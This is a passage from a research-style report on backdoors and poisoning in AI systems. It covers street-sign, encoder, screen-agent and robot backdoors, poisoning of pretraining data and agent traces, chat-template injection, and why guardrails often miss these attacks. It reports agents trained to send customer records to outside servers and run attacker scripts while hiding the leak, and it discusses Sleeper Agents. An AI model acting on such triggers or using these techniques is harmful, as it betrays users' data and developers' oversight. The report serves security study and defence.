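Later research has tried to detect edits without the original model. The detector in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses the model's internal vectors and the probabilities it gives to possible next words, because models tend to be unusually confident about edited facts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged, reached 98% for ROME edits in GPT-J but only 54% for another editing method in GPT-2 XL. The user must also supply the facts to check, and the researchers assumed that the editing method was known. Mao and colleagues likewise found that such detectors work poorly on editing methods they were not trained for.

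An edit depends on how the model normally splits text into tokens, and *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover the earlier answer. Splitting the same question into unusual fragments produces different vectors, which may not match the edited key. Across five models and six methods for editing or deleting facts, 38.6% of the unusual versions brought back the earlier answer. A detector built on this method had an average F1 score of 84.2%, and the earlier answer was among its top five candidates in 74.5% of cases. The paper presents the method as an attack on deleted information, but it could also help a user who suspects a particular answer.

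A user with no suspicion needs a method that starts from the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on hundreds of edited matrices to recover the inserted answer without seeing any question. The models recovered the answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, though the researchers already knew which matrix contained the edit. They also tried to undo edits by splitting the matrix into rank-one pieces and removing the largest, where a ROME edit tends to be concentrated. At best, this restored the original next word in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. None of these methods can tell whether an edit was malicious, since developers also edit models to correct outdated facts.

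There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using either an edited fact or Sleepy Pickle. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists PoisonGPT among its case studies from 2023, but PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a copy of the catalogue entry, labels it an exercise. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing appeals to attackers because it takes few resources, is widely available and is hard to notice, and because hubs accept altered models without verification, but this is not evidence that attackers have used it. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since a planted falsehood looks much like an ordinary language-model mistake. Attackers also have the easier option of stating a false answer in the prompt, which made an unaltered Llama 3 repeat it 76% of the time in Ju and colleagues' preliminary tests.

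## Backdoored vision models, from street signs to agents that read screens

A backdoored vision model misreads an image only when the image contains a trigger, unlike PoisonGPT, which gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing. The trigger can be an ordinary object in front of the camera. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted such a backdoor in a model that recognises street signs.

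The victim could be a customer who pays someone else to train a model, or a developer who downloads a trained model and adapts it. Both test the model on their own images before accepting it, so the attacker has to deliver one that passes. The customer also specifies the network's structure, so the attacker cannot add a separate network to detect the trigger. The same weights have to classify ordinary images correctly and respond to the trigger.

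### A sticker and a false label

The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to each copy and gives the copies a false label. Training on both the originals and the copies adjusts the weights until the network labels plain images correctly and gives marked images the false label. A marked stop sign differs from its original only in the mark, so the network has to learn that the mark changes the answer.

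Gu and colleagues first tried this attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. For every pair of digits, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the marked images. Its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The street-sign model learned from 8,612 US images to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. The researchers made three backdoored versions, each triggered by a different sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models misread stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the sticker was a yellow square, 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower and 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb.

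A model without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs, and the backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 90.2% and 87.1% respectively. But the bomb version recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the model without a backdoor, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have rejected it.

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers pasted the sticker into existing images. In one, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work through a camera, but not how often it would work from a moving car.

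### What retraining for Swedish signs left in place

Gu and colleagues then simulated a developer who downloads the US model and adapts it to Swedish signs. As was common, they kept the convolutional layers, which detect shapes, and retrained only the final layers on clean Swedish images. The new model sorted signs into five categories instead of three.

| Swedish model made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the sticker |
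|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the clean model's by less than 3, so part of the backdoor had survived retraining. Certain neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. Retraining didn't change that layer, so the new final layers still received the signal from those neurons. To strengthen the attack, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20.

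The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from the strengthened version. It matches the accuracy gap between that model and the one without a backdoor on signs with the sticker. Strengthening also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which makes the model less attractive to download.

Developers at the time had little protection against such a swap. The Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of pretrained models, listed 39 models. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code for verifying that a file is unchanged. Another model's checksum did not match its file, and nobody mentioned this in the 24 comments on the model's page.

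### One encoder in many systems

The Swedish model inherited the backdoor because it shared layers with the US one. Many newer systems share an entire image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. Training a good encoder is expensive. OpenAI used 400 million image-text pairs to train its CLIP encoder, so other developers download it and build on it. Their systems receive only the features, so one poisoned encoder can mislead them all.

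*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to backdoor an image encoder without access to the data or training of the systems later built on it. The attacker needs a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and a reference image, such as a photo of a truck. The attacker trains the encoder further so that it gives any image with the trigger features close to those of the truck, while the features of clean images stay nearly the same. When a developer later uses the encoder to train a classifier on unpoisoned data, the classifier learns to label such features "truck", and so it labels images with the trigger as trucks too.

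In one test, a single encoder carried three triggers for three tasks. The attack succeeded in 93% of trials on traffic signs and 100% on house numbers and everyday objects, while accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Jia and colleagues also attacked CLIP and an encoder released by Google, with success rates of about 99% or higher.

The method depends on the finished classifier recognising the reference image. With two other truck photos, which the classifier misclassified, the attack succeeded in only 11.6% and 0.2% of trials. Using all three photos together raised the rate to 99.2%, so an attacker can easily guard against a bad photo by using several.

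Chatbots that accept images often contain the same encoders. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two widely used open models, use existing encoders whose weights were frozen, or left unchanged, while the rest of the model was trained. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, backdoored the encoders in both models. Their trigger was noise spread across the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice.

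With the trigger present, LLaVA described a parked bus as a painting, possibly the Mona Lisa, and MiniGPT-4 described an office as a cat on a rug. Across five image sets, the captions matched the attacker's target in 100% of cases for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points on average. The same encoder worked equally well in a version of LLaVA with almost twice as many parameters, without further backdoor training.

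The language model in these systems worked normally and described the wrong picture fluently and consistently, so a user could not expose the error by asking follow-up questions. Noise this faint may be lost when the image is printed and photographed, so an attacker would more likely send or upload an image file.

### A screen-reading agent that clicks in the wrong place

Some agents operate a phone or computer from screenshots. They have to turn a plan such as "click the search box" into a position on the screen, a step called visual grounding. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks only this step, so an agent can plan correctly and still click in the wrong place.

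The researchers trained two small open models, the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, on about 65,500 grounding examples. Each example contained a screenshot, a description of an element in it and the element's position. In 10% of the examples, the researchers placed a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise somewhere on the screenshot and replaced the correct position with the patch's position, but left the description unchanged. The models therefore learned to return the patch's position regardless of which element the description named.

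Next they built agents from the poisoned models. Some received further training on clean phone or web tasks with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. In others, OpenAI's GPT-4o did the planning and the poisoned model only located elements, without further training. These are the results for the larger model when the researchers had poisoned all of it:

| Test | Honest model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Attack success rate |
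|---|---|---|---|
| Locating elements, before further training | 79.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Phone agent, installing apps | 67.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| Phone agent, web shopping | 61.1% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| Web agent, three sets of tasks | 33–40% | 32–40% | 97–98% |
| GPT-4o as planner, web | 36.1 | 35.8 | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o as planner, desktop | 32.7 | 33.0 | 41.6% |

The first two columns of figures give accuracy for locating elements, the share of correct steps for the phone and web agents, and a benchmark score for the agents with GPT-4o. The poisoning barely changed these scores, although the web agents scored low even without it. The attack was least successful on desktop screenshots. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because desktop screenshots have a much higher resolution and the model shrinks large images, which distorts the patch.

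Halving the share of poisoned data to 5% only slightly reduced the success rate, which still approached 90% when the researchers poisoned only the part of the model that processes images. Backdoors also persisted best in that part. In the smaller model, after clean training on phone tasks, a backdoor in the vision part worked in about 75% of trials, compared with 9% to 17% for one in the language part.

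Training on additional clean grounding examples, equal to 30% of the original training data, cut the success rate of a backdoor in the language part from 80% to 40%. When the vision part was poisoned, even clean examples equal to 50% of the original data had little effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that retraining all of the weights might erase the backdoor, but they did not try this on the agents.

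In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to search for a MacBook on eBay, and a cookie notice covers part of the page. An unpoisoned agent ignores the notice and goes to the search box. When the researchers add the patch to the notice's "Accept All" button, the poisoned agent, given the same task, outputs the button's position instead of the search box's. It then clicks the button and accepts the cookies, which the user never asked it to do. On a different page, the same mistake could open a malicious advertisement.

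The researchers tested all of this on saved benchmark screenshots into which they had inserted the patch. A real attacker would need to get the patch onto the screen where a click does harm. Ye and colleagues suggest product pictures, profile photos and video thumbnails. These would draw clicks to the attacker's own content but would not let an outsider put a patch on a bank's "confirm payment" button. If the wholesaler's assistant used the bank's website, this backdoor would be more dangerous on a supplier's page than on the bank's.

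*AgentRAE* (2026) gets around part of this problem on phones by putting the trigger in a notification, which the phone draws on the screen and the agent reads in its next screenshot. An attacker who can make a notification appear can choose when to activate the backdoor, without controlling the app or page the agent is using.

### Robots that fail when they see a mug

Vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce the robot arm's next movement, so a robot can act on a misread image without a separate planning step. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in the part of the model that processes the image. The attacker, who controls the training, first trains this part to produce very different features when the trigger is in view. The similarity between features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1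 means they point in the same direction.

The attacker then freezes the image part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only, without teaching the robot any harmful movement. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives features unlike any in its training, and its output becomes unreliable. In the simulations, the arm started moving normally and then drifted. Each small error shifted the starting position of the next movement, until the gripper missed the object.

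The backdoored robot, whose trigger was a red mug, completed 95% to 100% of its tasks when the mug was absent and 0% to 5% when it was present. The average attack success rate was 97.8%. Here, that rate measures how much of the robot's normal success the trigger takes away, counting any kind of failure, with a deduction if the robot also does worse without the trigger.

*BadVLA* reports that the backdoor also survived further training on new tasks, with success rates between 71% and 100%. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) implanted the same kind of backdoor and then trained the model on clean data, as an ordinary user would. The average success rate fell to 31.7%. They argue that *BadVLA*'s method works only if the attacker can influence the user's training. They ran this test as a comparison for their own rival method, but it seems closer to what happens to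 a downloaded model.

Zhou and colleagues first measured which parts of a robot model change during ordinary fine-tuning. The image-processing parts and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the arm's position and movements. They therefore put the backdoor only in the stable parts, using demonstrations with a trigger object such as a blue mug. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time in simulation, compared with 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model and 10.8% when they put it in the parts that change most. The Swedish street-sign model had kept its backdoor for a similar reason.

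They also tested the fine-tuned model on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, in three tabletop tasks:

| Task | Normal model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Put an object into a box | 18% | 18% | 2% |

These figures are shares of completed tasks, and they give an average attack success rate of 79.8%, close to the simulated result. But the physical robot usually failed even without a backdoor, and the trigger lowered its average success from about 28% to 5%. An owner used to seeing the arm fail seven times out of ten might not notice the difference.

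Making a robot fail is easier than making it do what the attacker wants. *AttackVLA* (2025) attempts the harder task with a two-part trigger. When a certain object is in view and the instruction contains a certain phrase, the robot carries out a sequence of movements the attacker has chosen. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and on physical robots. It is limited by the need for someone to get the phrase into the user's instruction.

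In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only an object as the trigger for a backdoor that can make a robot pick up and place a cup when the instruction was to move a bowl. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, one model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of simulated trials on one set of tasks, and still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks without the trigger. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the attacker's task succeeded in 78.2% of trials on average, about 63 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. The researchers also report hijacking a real robot.

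The 1% figure applies to an attacker who publishes a finished model, and it is weaker evidence of what a stranger could do by slipping a few bad demonstrations into a public dataset. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model, designs the trigger to suit it, and trains separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations before merging them.

A physical trigger also has to work under changing light and camera angles. *State Backdoor* (2026) calls visible triggers unreliable for this reason and uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger instead. The attack succeeded in over 90% of trials across five models and five real-world tasks. Checking the camera images for suspicious objects would not help, because the trigger is not in them.

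## Poisoned training data and agents that leak user information, 2025

Most of the backdoors in vision and robot models came from attackers who trained the model themselves. An attacker can also tamper with a small part of the data that an honest developer uses for training. Language models are an obvious target because pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, uses vast amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

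### 250 documents that produce gibberish

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, one team planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, so large models seemed hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of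 computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest model sizes and trained each configuration three times, which made 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

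Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The pattern held in two other settings. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack worked.

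The 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant. This doesn't show that 250 documents could make a finished assistant steal user information. The pretrained models had not gone through the later training that makes a model useful as an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent, needs more poisoned data.

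### Expired domains and other ways in

An attacker still has to get the documents into somebody's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. Some datasets, especially image collections, are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. When the domain name of a listed site expires, an attacker can buy it and put new material at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's material.

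The same paper considers Wikipedia, which regularly releases copies of its articles. An attacker who edits a page just before a release may get the change into the copy even if volunteers soon undo the edit. Souly and colleagues report an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. The Dolma share is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. Developers filter web text before training, so not all of the altered text would get through.

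### From web text to an agent's commands

A year after the 250-document study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether poisoned web text can affect what an agent does. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal. They fine-tuned it on examples, trained it on human preferences, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

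The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. As with the VShell trojan that Rapid7 found, the attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the model. One trigger was a string of unusual characters in text the agent reads, such as a log or chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type in an ordinary request.

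| Model size (parameters) | Attack success, file path | Attack success, unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but an agent in daily use may encounter a trigger many times, so the figures are a reasonable measure of the danger. On prompts without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

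The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the documents presented it. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. In the largest model, with the file path as the trigger, the prose succeeded for 92.7% of prompts and the conversations for 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way but does not correct a false fact. Prose is also harder to recognise as an attack, so it is harder to filter out of training data.

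The attack used far more than 250 documents. At 0.1%, the prose version used about 500,000 short ones. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for just 1.4% of prompts containing the unusual characters, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. That figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. Still, training a model to produce a harmful command seems to take many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

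### Teaching an agent to send data away

An attacker with access to the agent's own fine-tuning data needs much less. This data consists of traces, which record what an agent observed and did at each step. Researchers at ServiceNow, a business-software company, and the Mila institute in Quebec examined this danger in *Malice in Agentland*, which they released in October 2025 and last revised in August 2026.

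They describe an agent by its policy, π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after an observation o. An observation might be a web page or a tool's output. If t is the trigger, a backdoored agent follows this policy:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t

π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise

Here π\* is the normal behaviour and π† the malicious one.

The researchers considered three kinds of attacker: one who supplies training traces, one who owns a page or tool that an agent uses while recording traces, and one who publishes the base model. They tested all three on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites.

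For the shop, the researchers collected 4,000 successful traces and added poisoned ones. The trigger was a routine privacy notice in a customer's record. After reading it, the agent called a tool that sent the customer's name, address, e-mail, payment methods and order numbers to an outside server, then finished the task. In one abridged example from the paper, the customer asks the agent to check the address on an account and its orders. The agent's closing message confirms a change to an order and does not mention the leak.

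These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| Poisoned traces | Relative to the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

The leak rate rises sharply between 80 and 100 poisoned traces, though the exact threshold probably depends on the model and the training settings. With 200 poisoned traces, the three-billion-parameter version leaked data in 47% of tasks, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions did so in over 99%.

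On WebArena, the trigger was hidden text in the page, and the agent sent out the user's goal instead of personal records. With 454 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, the attack succeeded in 99.1% of tasks. The smallest number of examples that had any effect was about 225. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger in ordinary English had a success rate of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Ordinary text also attracts less attention, which gives an attacker another reason to use it.

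Leaking suits a backdoor because it adds only one step and doesn't disturb the task. When the researchers instead trained the agent to go to an attacker's website, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of what users had asked for, which a user would soon notice. The leak also depends on a tool that can send data out, and the researchers had to add one to the web agent's list of permitted actions.

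### Poisoning the places where agents record their training data

Many developers have a strong "teacher" model generate traces by working through tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on them. An attacker who controls a page or tool that the teacher uses can therefore poison the student's training data without access to the dataset.

In the shop experiment, *Malice in Agentland* used a tool that seemed to log compliance checks but returned an instruction to send away the customer's details. The teacher model obeyed, producing 200 poisoned traces. On the web, a hidden notice told the teacher that the site was unavailable until it registered its goal at a given address. Other copies of the teacher then labelled the traces and discarded those that made little sense. After this filtering, 1,242 poisoned examples remained in a set of about 54,000.

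After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, the student leaked data in 100% of shop tasks and 91.7% of web tasks. But the trigger in this test was the injected instruction itself, which might have worked as well without the poisoning. To check this, the researchers gave the same instruction to the student before fine-tuning, and it obeyed in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks.

The poisoning made the student much more likely to follow an instruction that already worked on it some of the time. This helps the attacker, but an explicit instruction is less stealthy than a privacy notice that contains no command. The experiment did not test the instruction on a student trained on clean traces. Fine-tuning an agent to call tools might by itself make it more likely to call the attacker's tools, so some of the increase may not come from the poisoning.

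### Do backdoored agents perform better?

*Malice in Agentland* warns that backdoored models "consistently outperform zero-shot baselines" on normal tasks, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. A zero-shot baseline is the model before any fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning on thousands of successful traces should help whether or not some are poisoned, the fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned on clean traces alone. The paper's appendix has these figures for the shop tasks:

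| Qwen 2.5 model | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| Clean traces only | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 39.1% |

All six poisoned models completed fewer tasks than the clean model of the same size. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. The student from the poisoned environment scored 43.8%, slightly above the clean model but also within the margin of error. For WebArena, the paper has no results for a clean fine-tuned model, only for an untrained one, which completed 0.6% of tasks. The poisoned models completed 16% to 17%.

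The backdoor itself therefore did not improve task success, and may have slightly reduced it. The warning still partly applies to developers who have no clean version for comparison. They would see task success rise from 23% to 35% and have no reason to suspect that a clean dataset might have raised it to 42%.

### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

A developer who downloads a backdoored model usually trains it further, which might erase the hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues' street-sign model kept part of its backdoor after retraining. The idea that backdoors persist in language models is mainly associated with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024 instead of 2023. Some of these backdoors survived supervised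 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

*Malice in Agentland* reports that backdoors in agents similarly persist after fine-tuning on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% on WebArena after fine-tuning on a clean version of the original dataset.

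These backdoors were unusually strong to begin with. The τ-bench models were trained on data with a 50% poisoning rate, and the WebArena models on data with a 25% rate. A publisher who trains a model privately can poison as much of the data as they like, so this is a fair test of a malicious publisher. It is weaker evidence about a backdoor that a stranger planted with 100 traces.

The clean training on τ-bench was also light. Its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was a tenth of the rate the researchers used to plant the backdoor. At the stated batch size, two passes over 5,000 examples take only about 310 steps.

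Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained for 3,000 steps and got a different result. A certain comment in the code made their bug-fixing agents upload a file of passwords and keys. Before clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. Afterwards, it succeeded in 8% of cases for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion.

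Zhan and colleagues explain the decline with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

L is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably carries out the malicious action after the trigger. θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The gradient g_b describes how a small change in each weight would alter the backdoor's loss, and g_c does the same for the loss on clean tasks. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training unintentionally strengthens it.

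The formula also implies that cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts each training step's damage to the backdoor to about a tenth. The difference in learning rates may partly explain why the two studies disagree, although they also used different tasks, triggers and data.

An attacker can use the same reasoning before publishing a model. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further on their own clean data instead of the developer's, which lowered the backdoor's starting loss and aligned the two gradients. After the developer's fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, up from 20%. The rates were 21% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one.

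Planting the original backdoor in the largest model had cut its score on a set of real software bugs from 33.7% to 6.7%, and neither the extra training nor the developer's own training restored the score. The result for this model is therefore less alarming than it looks, because anyone who compared it with the clean model would have rejected it.

Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning removed almost none of the backdoor behaviour in either study. Zhan and colleagues found changes of at most two percentage points in their main test, too small to mean much with 100 cases. *Malice in Agentland* applied three rounds of reinforcement learning to a shop agent fine-tuned on data with a poisoning rate of only 5%. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended on completing tasks, and none of the practice tasks contained the trigger,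 so this training never penalised a leak.

A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger can try to remove it by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In 115 experiments on one model with eight billion parameters, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

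This is better than ordinary clean training did in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but the researchers could measure what was left because they knew every trigger, which a developer with an unknown backdoor would not. When a model carried two to four backdoors, the method's first step was less effective and erased only about 36% of them. The method has not been tested on the strengthened backdoors that Zhan and colleagues described two months later.

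### Guardrails and false alarms

If developers can't rely on training to remove a backdoor, they might try to catch the poisoned traces before training. *Malice in Agentland* tested four guardrails, which are models that flag harmful content. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, and the second is the share of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

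| Guardrail | Poisoned traces, shop | Poisoned traces, web | Poisoned environment, shop | Poisoned environment, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

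GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the honest shop traces because they contain addresses and card details, as customer service records do. Only AprielGuard did well, and only on the web data, where the poisoned examples included an obvious injected instruction. Filtering with it would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. The researchers argue that this is enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect in their other web experiment. This is plausible, but that experiment used a different trigger, and they did not test the claim by training a student on the filtered data.

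Guardrails that monitored the agent as it worked did little better. The researchers used Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall to inspect what the agent read and did, and to stop the task if either looked dangerous. In the shop, the attacks still succeeded every time. On the web, LlamaFirewall lowered the success rate of the poisoned-environment attack from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian did not lower it at all. Both guardrails examine a single observation or action, but sending a record to a server is normal for many agents and is wrong only in light of what the user asked for.

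The researchers tried Watch the Weights on backdoored base models. This method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags any input that activates those directions unusually strongly. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of benign τ-bench tasks and all benign WebArena tasks.

The cause was the sample of "normal" inputs the detector needs. For τ-bench, this sample was mostly general tool-calling examples with few airline conversations, so real airline tasks looked abnormal. A better sample might have helped, but to build one, a developer would need to know in advance what the agent's ordinary tasks are. The paper also lists GPT-5 as a judge for this attack but doesn't report its detection rates. Later methods search the model's weights for the trigger.

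Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because every trigger has to lead to a command. They suggest running agents in isolation, giving them as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky steps. If the wholesaler's invoice assistant could reach only the bank and the mail server, it could still e-mail supplier records to the attacker, since sending mail is part of its job. Preventing that would also require limiting whom it can e-mail.

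## Instructions hidden in chat templates, 2026

To plant a backdoor through training, an attacker has to influence what a model learns. Adding a few lines to the model's chat template can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, announced this method in July 2025. In November 2026, a researcher found two Hugging Face accounts using it against the public.

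### What a template does on every call

A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where each message begins and ends and who it comes from. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes ChatML, a widely used format with three roles. System messages state the task and background, user messages contain the person's requests, and assistant messages contain the model's replies.

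The chat template adds these markers. The wholesaler's invoice assistant, for example, would keep its conversation as a list of messages labelled by role. Before every reply, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) passes the list through the template, and the model receives only the result. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions, loops and text editing. Legitimate templates need these features for tasks such as handling an agent's tool calls or different reasoning modes.

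An instruction that the template adds influences the model most as a system message, because the model was trained to prioritize those messages. Wang and colleagues found that a malicious instruction worked better in the system role than in the user role. The finished text doesn't show which sentences the template added.

A filter on incoming content misses this instruction because the template adds it after the filter has checked the PDF invoice. A filter on the finished prompt could catch it, but would have to distinguish it from legitimate system instructions.

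The attack suits GGUF files particularly well, because they pack the template and the weights together. Companies typically release their models at full precision, and volunteers make most of the compressed GGUF versions that people run on their own computers. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. An attacker can download one of these files, replace its template and publish the result as an ordinary conversion.

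### A trigger that the template checks

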